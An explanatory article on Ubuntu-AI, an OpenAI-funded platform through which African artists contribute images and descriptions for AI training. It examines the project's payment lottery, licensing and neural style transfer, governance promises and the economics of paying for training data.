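# Ubuntu-AI: training data, payment and ownership for African artists

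## The grant, the team and the problem they chose

Ubuntu-AI is an experimental online platform where African artists and craftspeople provide pictures and written descriptions of their work for training artificial intelligence (AI). Its makers want AI companies to pay for this material, with the money going to the artists, and want the artists to eventually run the platform themselves. A team led by Ron Eglash at the University of Michigan built it in 2023 with a grant from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

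### The Democratic Inputs programme

The grant came from Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that OpenAI's nonprofit organisation launched on 25 May 2023. In its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would try out democratic ways of setting the rules for AI systems, within the limits of the law. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then decides by a transparent method, such as a majority vote or a randomly drawn jury. The sample questions all concerned how a model should behave, such as whether a chatbot should give medical or legal advice, or how an image generator should picture "a CEO" when the user has asked for nothing more precise.

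Each team had to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI favoured processes that could run online and scale, but acknowledged that this might lose some benefits of meeting in person. The results would not bind the company, at least for now.

OpenAI limited the programme to model behaviour because it could test behaviour directly, by changing a model to follow a recommended policy and comparing versions. It said a democratic process might also settle questions about economic impact and the distribution of benefits, but it left those questions outside the grant. Ubuntu-AI addresses them because the team proposed to study the economics of AI instead of deliberation, and OpenAI agreed.

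According to OpenAI's January update, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose ten, including Ubuntu-AI. Other winners built video tools for group discussion, voting schemes and methods for turning public opinion into policy. In its lessons from the programme, OpenAI gave Ubuntu-AI one sentence, under a heading about reaching people across the digital divide, and presented payment as a way to "directly incentivize participation". This reading is narrower than that of the team, which treated payment as the subject of the experiment and not as a way to recruit for it.

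### Who did what

Eglash and Audrey Bennett, both professors at the University of Michigan's Stamps School of Art & Design, received the grant, according to the school's *Ubuntu-AI*. Micheal Nayebare, a doctoral candidate at the university's School of Information who is originally from Uganda, coded the platform. He drew on his interviews with artisans in Detroit about how AI might help their work. Local project managers in Africa dealt with art and design collectives there, though the school does not name them.

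*Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, dated 29 September 2023) gives the fullest account of the project. Its other four authors are Ussen Kimanuka, Rehema Baguma, Joshua Mounsey and Ciira Maina. Bennett is not among them, but she co-wrote *AI governance through fractal scaling* (Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on the same work.

Baguma is an associate professor of information systems at Makerere University in Uganda and a member of the team that drafted a continental AI strategy for Africa. The speaker list for OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), where the ten teams showed their prototypes, gives her post and describes Mounsey as a data and AI ethicist with experience of UK government data policy. Kimanuka and Maina are in electrical engineering departments in Kenya, Kimanuka at an institute of the Pan African University in Nairobi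 and Maina at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Nyeri.

What these four people did is mostly undocumented. Kimanuka's profile in the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Speakers Profiles* (2024) lists "building a platform" of this kind among his collaborative work, but does not include which part he built. Baguma, Maina and Mounsey co-wrote the interim report, but there is no description of their tasks. The gap matters more here than in most projects because the team's whole argument is about who controls a system, and the two grant holders and the programmer all worked in Michigan.

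### The AI double bind

Nayebare and colleagues set out to solve a problem they call the AI double bind. Companies gather training data by taking images and text from artists without permission or payment. An artist who objects might try to withhold their work. But AI is becoming the way people reach knowledge of all kinds, and according to the team, work that is missing from the data will also be missing from the answers, which makes the artist invisible. Fear of this pushes artists to give up any claim of ownership and let their work be used without payment, a pressure the team compares to blackmail.

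According to the university, Eglash and Bennett apply the idea to Black creators in particular. Others have long exploited these creators' intellectual property, and a technology trained without their work would exclude them further.

Two steps in this argument are weaker than the word "bind" suggests. The first is the assumption that artists can withhold their work. They can't withhold anything already online from a company that takes images without asking, so the dilemma fits a weaver whose cloth has never been on the internet better than a painter with a gallery website. The second is the link between training data and visibility. A few hundred pictures can disappear among billions, so an artist may hand over everything and still never appear in an answer. A chatbot that searches the web while it replies can also find a page that was never in its training data. These points weaken the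 claim that artists must give up their data to be seen, but not the complaint that their work is taken without payment.

The team offers one informal query as evidence that AI already overlooks African art. They asked an AI-driven website for example questions about African art, and they write that the results dealt almost entirely with Africa's relevance to Europe. They quote two: "When did Pablo Picasso become influenced by African art?" and "What was the primitivist art movement?" They do not name the website, give the wording of their request or report how many questions it returned.

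The team's suspicion is plausible, but this query adds very little support for it. It shows that such a skew can occur but not how often, because language models give different answers to the same request on different runs. Another run, or another system, might have produced questions about Benin bronzes. There was also no comparison with art from elsewhere. If the site's questions about Japanese prints had turned out to be mostly about Van Gogh, the problem would be a general European slant rather than one specific to Africa. Nor does the query identify the cause. The training data may contain little about African art, or it may contain plenty and the website may be predicting what its English-speaking visitors usually ask. More pictures from African artists would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. A proper test would give a fixed set of requests to several systems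 many times and have people who know the field grade the results.

### Value extraction and generative justice

The team treats the double bind as one case of value extraction, which means taking value from nature, workers or communities in a way that weakens their ability to renew it. Forests and soils regenerate until clear-cutting and overloaded carbon sinks stop them. Skilled work gives people pride in what they make, while dull, badly paid tasks wear them out. Communities renew themselves through civic life and everyday socialising, which suffer when companies design social media to capture attention and personal data. Nayebare and colleagues hold that the damage is the same whether the value goes to a corporation or to a communist state. They expect AI to worsen all three kinds of extraction through its carbon footprint, labour practices and demand for other people's media.

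This scheme is older than the grant. Eglash, Robert and colleagues had already sorted the harms of mass production under labour, ecological and social value in *Automation for the Artisanal Economy*, which the journal *AI & Society* accepted in August 2019. They took the underlying idea from Karl Marx, who wrote of the "alienation" of labour value, meaning that something that rightly belongs to workers has gone to someone else. They rejected his remedy because state-owned factories had alienated workers just as badly. The social harm they described in 2019 was mostly consumerism, including clickbait and marketing. By 2023 they had fitted AI training into the same scheme, with the taking of data as the social harm.

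The fit is imperfect because a felled tree is gone, whereas copying a photograph of a basket leaves both the photograph and the basket intact. If copying uses anything up, it must be the maker's income, and with it the means to keep making. Eglash and colleagues came close to this point in 2024, when they attributed the financial harm to AI's ability to enter the market niches of the artists whose work trained it. Evidence could support or refute that version of the claim for individual artists and markets.

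Against extraction Eglash sets a principle he calls generative justice, which has no connection with generative AI. He defined it in 2016 through three rights:

1. Everyone has the right to generate unalienated value (value that stays with, or returns to, the people or ecosystems that produced it) and to share directly in its benefits.
2. Those who generate value have the right to create their own conditions of production.
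3. Communities that generate value have the right to nurture ways of circulating it that can sustain themselves.

The team compares Ubuntu-AI to composting. An organic farmer returns leftover plants and other organic waste to the soil, enriching it for the next crop. Ubuntu-AI is meant to sustain the artists it depends on in the same way. Eglash and colleagues would rather develop technologies that avoid extraction from the start than use the more familiar remedy of taxing its proceeds and sharing them out afterwards. They think such redistribution from above is often unhelpful, citing the poverty, pollution and loss of civil rights in communist states.

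Payment alone would not meet this standard. An artist who got a fair fee from a platform that Michigan researchers continued to run would have the first right but not the second. The interim report therefore says that contributors must have value returned to them and must ultimately have democratic control of the platform.

### A borrowed name

Ubuntu is an African ethical idea that people often summarise as "I am because we are". Nayebare and colleagues credit earlier writers, including Sabelo Mhlambi and Abeba Birhane, with bringing it to AI.

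Mhlambi's 2020 paper is about what makes someone a person. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that Mhlambi wants to shift the emphasis from a person's rationality to their relations with other people. According to Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi then argues that the harms of AI, and of automated decision-making in particular, are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood. Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, starts from the way machine learning perpetuates old patterns of discrimination and calls for a similar shift from rational to relational thinking about persons, data and justice. Birhane describes the paper as mainly critical reflection and puts the word "solutions" in quotation marks.

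Neither argument, then, is a plan for paying artists. Mhlambi came closer to one elsewhere, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that AI takes data from marginalised communities and delivers the profits to people who are already wealthy. But the team itself took the step from relational ethics to a platform, and that step depends on what "relational" means. In the interim report, ubuntu matches generative justice "insofar as" one understands "relational" to mean the opposite of "alienated". *Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), a later version on the project's website, makes that condition a matter of definition. The earlier wording was more careful, because a landlord and a tenant can have a close relationship and the landlord may still take too much.

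Ubuntu also poses a problem for any scheme in which individuals sign over their own data. The usual model of data governance treats privacy as a personal right and consent as a single transaction. Writers who draw on ubuntu object that data about one person affects others, so individuals cannot fully exercise data rights alone, as the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains. For example, if a weaver uploads a cloth in a pattern that a whole town weaves, it is unclear whose consent would be enough.

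### Why African art, and what the team hoped to do

Nayebare and colleagues give two reasons for choosing African art and design. First, Africans suffered colonial injustice and are due reparations. Second, because economic domination of the continent continues, its artists are especially exposed to the double bind, with little accurate information about them in circulation and little attention paid to them. The first reason would apply equally to African farmers or miners. The second is more specific to art, but it relies on the query about Picasso. Experience must have influenced the choice too. Eglash and Bennett had spent two decades building teaching software around the patterns in traditional crafts, including work in Ghana, and had recently been trying to help African artists return some of the value of their work to their communities.

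Two of the project's three aims were to offer fairer and more democratic terms for machine learning, so that the threat of exclusion could no longer force people to give their data away, and to gather richer and more accurate material on African art from the people who make it, so that AI systems would not leave it out. Each aim addresses one side of the double bind. The second could succeed without the first if a company trained on excellent new data about African textiles and paid nobody. The first also depends on companies wanting the material enough to accept the terms, which is a lot to ask when the artists' weakness is that companies can do without them.

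The third aim was to refine the design in real use until it could serve as a general model for any field of machine learning. At the prototype event, a questioner raised the cultures of ethnic minorities in China. A speaker for the team replied that they wanted something that would work for any subject and any place, as long as it stayed anchored in those who produce the value. The speaker counted ecosystems among these producers and gave the example of an Ethiopian basket, made of bright thread wrapped around a core of grass. Climate change now threatens that grass.

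## How artists contribute work and what say they have

Artists can join Ubuntu-AI only by invitation. For example, a woman in Ghana who prints adinkra, a cloth stamped with symbols, can upload her work only after an organisation she belongs to has vouched for her and invited her.

### Admission by invitation

Nayebare and colleagues leave it to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as artists' associations, textile guilds and groups that work with women crafters, to keep lists of their genuine members and invite them to register. They did this partly to save themselves work, since a guild already knows which of its members print cloth. The small research team expected to be overwhelmed if artists applied one by one and it had to check each person's identity and craft, often from another continent.

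At OpenAI's prototype event, a speaker for the team called this "outsourcing our vetting process" when asked how to stop people from stealing the data. Vetting controls who can upload pictures, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the ones the platform displays to the public. It does keep out impostors, such as someone with no connection to Ghana who tries to upload computer-generated "adinkra" in the hope of being paid.

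An artist who belongs to no organisation, such as a cloth printer who works alone, cannot join, however good her work, and she may be one of the people AI systems have the least information about. Low-income artists who do belong to an NGO risk depending on it for both admission and access to buyers, because the sales link beside their pictures may lead to the NGO's site. The team's papers do not name the NGOs, and they give no rules for admission or any way to appeal against a refusal.

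The team knew that its approach would limit Ubuntu-AI's size. Another questioner at the event asked whether Ubuntu-AI could rival Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. The speaker replied that there is a trade-off between authenticity and scale, because with an open call the team couldn't tell whether an applicant was really an African artist. Existing contributors could perhaps vouch for a neighbour who doesn't belong to a guild, but the team doesn't discuss this option.

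### The upload and the dataset

Once registered, the printer uploads a photograph of her cloth and describes how she made it and what it is for. The description may be worth more than the photograph, which doesn't show which bark went into the dye or that a family ordered the cloth for a funeral. In his summary of the project, Kimanuka calls African art, architecture, jewellery and clothing poorly documented, and the descriptions are supposed to fill that gap in the makers' own words. The platform then shows the cloth to the public, with a link to where she sells it and a contact form for people who want to license the image.

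The Stamps School of Art & Design reports 400 contributors from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. It does not break the figure down by country or craft, or say how many images the artists uploaded. The total is below the 500 that OpenAI had wanted, but most of the other projects asked people for opinions, and it is harder to recruit artists who will hand over their work.

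But 400 contributors is very few for training a language model. If each wrote 300 words, the collection would total 120,000 words, about the length of a long novel. Large language models are trained on trillions. The team could use a collection this size to adjust an existing model, or as a reference library for a chatbot to search, but could not build a capable model from these descriptions alone.

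### Prompts as a test

The printer also writes contributor prompts. These are questions that someone might ask an AI, and the answers should lead to her work. For adinkra, Nayebare and colleagues suggest "which plants make the dyes in Ghana's adinkra". They added this step because their earlier query had produced questions about Picasso. They plan to put the artists' questions to a language model based on the collected data.

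Nayebare and colleagues call this the "human reinforcement" part of generative AI, apparently meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare or score a model's answers to prompts, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. The researchers object that companies have had this work done for low pay, at a stressful pace and sometimes with exposure to disturbing material. On Ubuntu-AI, an artist writes prompts as part of a contribution she may be paid for. She also wants to write them well so that people who ask about dyes find her.

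This would be a better way to get prompts written. But someone also has to score the answers, and the team does not say who would do that or whether they would be paid. A collection of African art involves little of the worst existing work, such as reading violent or abusive text to teach a chatbot to avoid it, so Ubuntu-AI has little to offer the people who do that work now.

A model can correctly answer the question about adinkra plants by naming a tree, without mentioning any printer. Language models do not normally record which text a fact came from, so a model could learn about the bark from a printer's description and send nobody to her. To lead people to her, the system would have to look up her entry and cite it, as a chatbot with web search can. The plant question tests only the model's accuracy, so a question such as "Who prints adinkra near Kumasi?" would be a better test of whether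 people can find her.

No trained language model or test result appears in the published accounts. In 2024, Eglash and colleagues wrote that the platform was gathering data in bulk, under licence, for "LLM-style processes", but they did not describe a model.

An outside review, *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024), describes a more ambitious system. Moats and Ganguly examined the ten funded projects and interviewed Eglash. They write that the team developed an image generation platform which "would be consensually trained" on the artists' data, using a new design that could always trace an output back to particular artists. That would largely solve the problem of credit, but the team's own papers do not describe such a design. They describe neural style transfer, an existing method that redraws one chosen picture in the visual style of another.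 The user picks the artwork at the start, so nobody has to trace it afterwards. Moats and Ganguly may have heard about a plan that was never published, or they may have conflated the two ideas.

### False entries and the Wikipedia comparison

Because the prompts are supposed to bring attention, artists have a motive to exaggerate. The printer might claim to be the last person using an old recipe, or attach questions about every Ghanaian textile to one piece of cloth. Nayebare and colleagues raise this objection themselves, but reply that attempts to "game the system" are probably fixable and, more importantly, "a good problem to have", since they come from letting people decide what to submit. Companies tend to avoid the problem by taking that decision away, either by surveilling workers or by collecting data without people's knowledge. The team hypothesizes that giving people the choice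 first and dealing with abuses as they appear will lead to a more democratic design.

That is a fair reason to tolerate some abuse, but it doesn't help detect it. NGO vetting helps little, because a guild can confirm that a member prints adinkra without checking her recipe. The prompts help even less if the person who wrote the description also decides which answers are right, because a model that had learned a false recipe from her would pass her test.

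Nayebare and colleagues compare their approach to Wikipedia. They would rather collect knowledge from many makers than judge a model by how closely its answers match those of experts, as set down in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They call this aim "low mimicry, high democracy". Unlike Wikipedia, which has strict standards for citing outside sources, Ubuntu-AI had no citation rule, and the team wanted contributors to decide whether to adopt one.

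There is a good case for leaving this open, because a strict rule would shut out the undocumented knowledge that the platform exists to collect. A printer who learned the dye from her aunt, for example, has no book to cite. The team also suggests that an AI could start a conversation between people whose entries conflict. This seems better suited to craft, since two printers who name different trees might both be right about their own towns.

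Wikipedia depends on open editing as well as citations. Almost anyone can join, and editors can correct or delete each other's text. Contributors to Ubuntu-AI need an invitation, and the only way the team describes for them to respond to an entry is to comment on it. If five printers disputed a recipe, it would stay in the dataset until whoever runs the platform removed it.

### Comments first, ownership later

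When the team wrote its interim report in September 2023, commenting was the only working democratic feature. Artists could comment on one another's work, and the platform stored the comments. Nayebare and colleagues admitted that the democratic side was "so far relatively shallow". They promised to add forums for deeper discussion soon and, eventually, deliberation software, so that ownership and governance could pass fully to the contributors.

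The later version on the project's website was written after the team had distributed more than $40,000 to artists, but it still describes comments as the only working feature and repeats the promise of forums in the same words. Kimanuka's summary mentions artists taking part in discussions about AI, though he may mean the comments. In 2024 Eglash and colleagues reported that they were "engaging the artists in conversations" about how the artists would like to see AI used. These conversations are a form of consultation. Artists would have control only if they could overrule the researchers, and no published account describes them doing so.

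Eglash and colleagues call their gradual approach "participatory synergy". Designers begin with a temporary scaffolding and rework it as users contribute ideas and experience. This is a sensible way to start, since hundreds of strangers in seven countries can hardly design a website together before it exists. But the team set no date or conditions for handing over the platform. A handover would also need a legal body to own the platform, money to keep it running and rules about voting. Someone would have to decide whether the guild gets a vote or only its members do, and whether a printer with one upload counts for as much as a studio with fifty. Until such questions are settled, the artists lack the control that generative justice requires.

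### The upcycling tool

The interim report suggested that contributors, once in charge, might add AI tools for their own use, but the first tool came before the forums. It helps with upcycling, or making new products from waste or leftover material. An artist enters a photograph of her scraps with a written request, and the tool returns a picture of something she could make. In examples published by the Stamps School, the tool uses one set of fabric scraps to produce pictures of three bags, shaped like a hexagon, a geodesic dome and a flower. The school says that the artists helped develop the tool and have tried a prototype, but it does not say how many did so or what they thought of it.

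Generative Justice's *UPCY*, on the team's website, describes what seems to be the same tool or a successor. It compares two pictures of a jacket made from the same three textile scraps, one generated by UPCY and the other by DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. DALL-E's jacket included the leopard print but bore little resemblance to the other two patterns. According to the page, this was because DALL-E turned the scraps into words and had no word for those two. UPCY uses a language model for the jacket's structure and a separate style transfer algorithm for the patterns, so the patterns don't have to be described in words. That would be an advantage for our printer, whose symbols an image generator may have no words for.

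The explanation is plausible, but one pair of pictures can't support the website's general claim that UPCY performs better than DALL-E for artisans. Bennett told the Stamps School that, in her experience, image tools don't reproduce the same results from the same prompts. A fair comparison would involve testing both tools several times on each of many sets of scraps and asking artisans which designs they could sew, since a jacket that looks convincing in a picture may need more cloth than the scraps provide.

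Generative Justice also says that a "grassroots collective" owns UPCY, but doesn't name it. A student project on an upcycling tool from the same research group suggests the collective is in Detroit. In *Iterative GUI Designs for the Progression of Artisanal Businesses*, Bennett, Eglash and Honge describe an image generator designed with small businesses in the city and hosted on Artisanal Futures, a worker-owned platform. After several rounds of feedback, they replaced a confusing set of controls with three modes, called Quick Try, Structured and Pre-Trained. They also let artisans train a model for their own images and share its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with one another. If this tool is UPCY, the African artists who tried the prototype may have no share in it.

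A separate study, *Specialized AI for Upcycling In Artisanal Communities*, addresses the same problem. Echere worked with 28 artisans from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda on a framework for training a specialised model, and compared that model with a generic one. The abstract gives no results and mentions no connection with Ubuntu-AI.

### Open code, closed data

The team declared all its code open source but withheld the data. Anyone may use the code to build a similar platform for another field, and the team had already been asked for an African American version and was seeking funding for it. Withholding the data makes sense because no company would pay for a collection it could download for free. But it also means that whoever runs the platform holds the collection, and the researchers run it until the promised handover.

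OpenAI published the ten teams' code in January 2024. The shared repository, which OpenAI (2023) had created the previous July, includes a folder for Ubuntu-AI. Nobody changed the repository between 5 March 2024 and late January 2025, but the team could have continued to develop the website elsewhere.

In the team's last dated description of the platform, an article accepted in July 2024, Eglash and colleagues write that it "slowly grows". Some of the work has since turned towards Detroit. The researchers planned to use a further university grant to bring together six undergraduates, six Detroit artisans and African artists to make products from designs licensed through Ubuntu-AI. The group's wider work on local economies continues in a paper by Robinson, Eglash and colleagues, including Nayebare, in *Computing for Community-Based Economies* (2025). The Stamps School described Nayebare's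 dissertation, on how AI can benefit worker-owned production, as still in progress, and a finished version does not seem to have appeared. For it, he has been asking artisans on both sides of the Atlantic which parts of their work they want to keep strictly human. No published account says whether Ubuntu-AI was still admitting artists in 2025 or 2026, or whether its forums ever opened.

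## How money is meant to return to artists

Nayebare and colleagues designed three ways for an artist on Ubuntu-AI to earn money. AI companies would pay into a return fund for access to the whole dataset. Members of the public could follow a link and buy the work itself. Anyone who wanted to use a particular picture could negotiate a licence with the artist.

### The return fund and its lottery

In the 2023 design, the platform would pass the companies' money on to artists by lottery. To start the fund, Nayebare and colleagues set aside $40,000 of the OpenAI grant, enough to give $1,000 to an "artist of the week" for 40 weeks.

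The Ubuntu-AI team chose a lottery because, in their view, paying people for their data has "never worked well". Companies value data only in bulk, so each person's share is tiny. In the team's example, a $40,000 fund split equally among 40,000 artists would pay each of them $1, less than it costs to send the money.

The platform was much smaller than that, with 400 artists. An equal split would have given each of them $100, which is worth sending. If each transfer costs $5, paying everyone would cost $2,000 in fees and leave each artist with $95. The lottery needs only 40 transfers, which would cost $200. Each artist would have a 1 in 400 chance of winning $1,000 in each of 40 draws, so their expected payment would still be $100 before fees, and $99.50 after. The lottery would therefore save the average artist $4.50, but at least 360 of the 400 would get nothing. With 40,000 artists, fees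 for an equal split would come to $200,000, five times the fund, and the case for a lottery would be much stronger.

A better argument for the lottery at the smaller size is that a large sum can buy things that a small one can't. A cloth printer might buy a sewing machine with $1,000 but not with $100. The team says that ubuntu in practice often involves pooling resources, and cites research on rotating savings clubs, whose members pay regularly into a pot and take turns receiving all of it. Unlike the members of such a club, though, most artists in this lottery would never get a turn. Paying $1,000 to each of the 400 artists would take $400,000 and, at one payment a week, nearly eight years.

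Nayebare and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery is "depersonalized and individualized", which fits poorly with ubuntu. But they say the lottery is only one feature of the platform, and they plan to let groups bundle their tickets and split any winnings. The table shows how this would work for 400 artists with one ticket each, if past winners stay in the draw.

| Artists in the group | Chance of winning in a given week | Chance of at least one win in 40 weeks | Each member's share of a win |
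|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 9.5% | $1,000 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 64% | $100 |
| 40 | 10% | 98.5% | $25 |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | $2.50 |

The expected total is $100 per artist in every row. Pooling only reduces the risk, and if all 400 artists formed one group, the money would again be split equally. This wouldn't have to bring back the transfer costs, because a guild could receive one payment and hand out cash at its next meeting. Ten printers who know each other could also agree to spend a win on shared equipment, which is closer to ubuntu than a series of individual prizes. But the team never reported building a pooling feature.

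### What happened to the fund

In the later version on the project's website, the team mentions neither the lottery nor the requirement that companies pay into a fund. They write that they used the grant to pay artists for taking part, "just to get the system started", and that artists have received over $40,000. Kimanuka's undated summary, however, describes weekly lotteries with a cash prize and a feature on the winner, so it is unclear whether about 40 artists got $1,000 each or several hundred got around $100. Anyone copying the scheme would need to know, because the two methods could have very different effects on who joins and who stays.

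The money came from a research grant. Kimanuka also describes AI companies paying for access to the data, but names none, and no published account shows a company paying into the fund.

By 2024, Eglash and colleagues were criticising data dividends, which are payments to people for the use of their data. They argue that the payments are meagre and open to manipulation, and that art expresses human agency and creativity and so is more than mere "data". They prefer to license images from individual artists.

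Under the Ubuntu-AI proposal, companies would still license the data in bulk, and all net profit would go back to the artists. This is hard to distinguish from a data dividend. The proposal doesn't include a rule for dividing the profit, and an equal split would again give each artist F/N. Whoever runs the platform would also decide which costs to deduct before calculating net profit, and hosting bills and a manager's salary could easily use up a small payment.

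### Sales links and the cost of shipping

The sales links don't depend on AI companies. Someone in Chicago who likes a printer's cloth can click through to the printer's gallery or guild shop and order it. This is probably the easiest of the three routes for an artist to understand. The team has published no sales figures and does not say whether the guilds take a commission.

Eglash came to see overseas sales as far from ideal. He told the Stamps School of Art & Design that shipping has a huge carbon footprint and takes much of the profit. In their 2024 article, he and his colleagues count those emissions as a form of value extraction. Sending a picture file avoids nearly all of these emissions, which is one reason the team turned to licensing.

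Another reason may be foreign demand. CSDT's *How Does AI Work as a Creative Tool?*, a page from the teaching software that Eglash's group develops, explains that "international buyers tend to want kente weavers to keep making kente". New styles are therefore hard to sell, and the page raises the possibility that AI could open other markets for traditional designs. Students use the software to apply the look of African cloth to pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*. The textile makers agreed to this for educational purposes, and in return the group helped them set up an online store, an arrangement that suits classrooms better than companies.

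### Licences and neural style transfer

Nayebare and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants to base futuristic buildings on African baskets, as in the *Black Panther* films, and could now pay a basket maker for a licence. Others might want a high-resolution image for a book or a live weaving demonstration for a class. According to the Stamps School, visitors can also negotiate a licence to use an image for training AI.

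Individual negotiation lets artists set their own terms, but it favours whoever knows the market prices. A film studio knows what it usually pays for a design, while a basket maker may not know the usual price and may accept far too little. A standard licence with a minimum price would help, but the team has not published one.

For AI uses, the team focuses on neural style transfer, which *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced. A user picks a content picture, such as a photograph of a street, and a style picture, such as the printer's cloth. A neural network already trained to recognise objects processes both through layers of filters, each of which responds to a visual feature such as an edge or a patch of colour. The program then starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step to reduce two kinds of error.

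The content loss compares the new picture with the photograph, position by position. If X<sub>ij</sub> is the response of filter i at position j in the new picture, and C<sub>ij</sub> is its response in the photograph, then

$$L_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(X_{ij} - C_{ij}\right)^2$$

A small content loss means that the new picture shows roughly the same things in the same places.

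The style loss ignores position. For each pair of filters, the program multiplies their responses at every position and adds up the results:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} X_{ik}X_{jk}$$

A large value means that two features tend to occur together, as dark stamped lines and a reddish background might on adinkra cloth. The program calculates the same values for the cloth, and the style loss is a weighted sum of the squared differences over several layers. It then minimises the two losses together:

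$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$$

Raising β relative to α makes the image look more like the cloth and less like the street. Gatys and colleagues set β to 1,000 or 10,000 times α in most of their examples.

Because the user chooses the style picture, a platform can record the artist's name and charge a fee before running style transfer. But anyone can avoid the fee by saving the picture from its public page and running style transfer on their own computer. The arrangement also pays nothing for the other people's photographs used to train the network.

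### Why a large model makes attribution harder

A large image generator may learn from hundreds of millions of pictures, which all adjust the same weights, and its outputs don't list their sources. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) count training images as influential if the model could no longer produce the output without them. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model on every possible subset of its data, so they instead make the model "unlearn" the output and measure which training images it then handles worse.

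For a model trained on 100,000 images, an accurate version of this method took two hours per output, while image services typically charge five to ten cents per picture. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a faster system to predict the slow method's rankings, which cut the time to a few seconds. They also applied it to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but retraining that model to confirm the results would have cost too much. Outsiders who can't inspect the model have even less information, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) calls effective attribution in that situation an open challenge.

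Even perfect attribution might not earn artists much. Wang and colleagues removed between 500 and 4,000 influential images at a time in their retraining tests on the smaller model. If a service split an entire five-cent fee equally among the makers of 500 images, each would get a hundredth of a cent. This is again the F/N problem, which style transfer avoids because it uses one chosen source. The traceable image generator that Moats and Ganguly describe would also face this problem if it were built.

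### Designed in Africa, made in Detroit

In one early trial, the researchers used an artwork licensed through Ubuntu-AI and a photograph of one of their partners in Detroit to produce a portrait of him. It had the rich colours of the original artist, whose style draws on traditional Ethiopian art. The Stamps School doesn't report the fee. Because the researchers themselves were the customers, the trial shows that the process can work but not that anyone else would pay for it.

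The products planned for Detroit would also start from licensed designs, and artisans there would make them with laser cutters and 3D printers. The team would use AI to research which products might sell, and would market them through the Artisanal Futures platform. Eglash suggests that AI could also help with "translating" an original design into something ready for fabrication (Hindi, 2024, *Ron Eglash earns OVPR anti-racism grant*).

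The plan avoids shipping finished goods across the Atlantic, but it also moves the work of making them. A weaver who sells a blanket earns money for both the pattern and her days at the loom, but if a workshop in Detroit cuts her pattern into a lampshade, she earns money only for the pattern. This would be welcome extra income if she kept weaving, since she could license the pattern many times, but a bad deal if the lampshades replaced her blankets. The arrangement therefore suits a painter or graphic designer better than someone whose skill is mostly in making things.

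### Why a company would pay

Hindi reports that Eglash wants to combine licences with technical access controls to stop companies from taking images without paying. But the images have to stay public so that buyers can find them. The platform could display small versions and require a login for the full-size files and longer descriptions, though the team has not described such an arrangement.

A company that wants to stay within the law can also get its images elsewhere. Eglash and colleagues concede that AI companies are rich enough to buy massive image archives, and cite OpenAI's agreement with Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. They worry that strict laws would merely stop small companies from competing. They don't give a price per image for the Shutterstock deal, but Ubuntu-AI would probably have to charge much more than a bulk supplier. If each of its 400 artists contributed ten pictures,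 a company would have to pay $10 per picture for each artist to get $100.

To justify that, the collection would need to offer something the archives lack, and it may do so. Tita (2026), in *Africa's Creative Work Is Training AI. Who Makes the Terms Count?*, recalls a generative model that was asked for aso-oke, a handwoven Yoruba cloth, and produced an image that was "polished, cinematic, and wrong". A company that wanted to correct such mistakes would need material from people who know the cloth. But it may not think the corrections are worth paying for, since most of its users wouldn't notice the mistakes.

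In July 2026, a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and authors and publishers, worth about $3,000 per book, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. Lawyers' fees come out of the total first. At $3,000 per work, one picture from each Ubuntu-AI artist would bring in $1.2 million, thirty times the original fund.

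But Anthropic paid the $3,000 because it had used pirated copies, and the court's earlier ruling still allows companies to train on books they acquire legally, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains. The figure is therefore not the market price of training data, and buying the books would have cost far less. The settlement also required more paperwork than most craftspeople have. Claim Depot's *Anthropic Settles Copyright Class Action for $1.5 Billion* lists a copyright registration number among the criteria. Rightsholders outside the United States could claim, but their works had to meet the same criteria.

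The case suggests that how a company obtains a work can matter more than whether it trains on the work. If so, the team has a legal as well as a commercial reason to restrict access. A company that broke into a closed dataset would be closer to Anthropic's position than a company that copied pictures from a public page. But dozens of other AI copyright suits are still in the courts, and their outcomes could make public pictures safer or riskier to use.

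Artists also need to find out when someone breaks their terms. Tita describes DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a language spoken in Kenya. The people recorded set the condition that nobody may clone or imitate their voices. Lilian Wanzare, who directs the centre that published the collection, told Tita that people had downloaded it but nobody had returned to ask permission for a specific use. There is no evidence that anyone has broken the condition, but it is unclear how the centre would know. An Ubuntu-AI artist who licensed a picture for one poster would have the same difficulty finding out if the buyer later used it to train a model.

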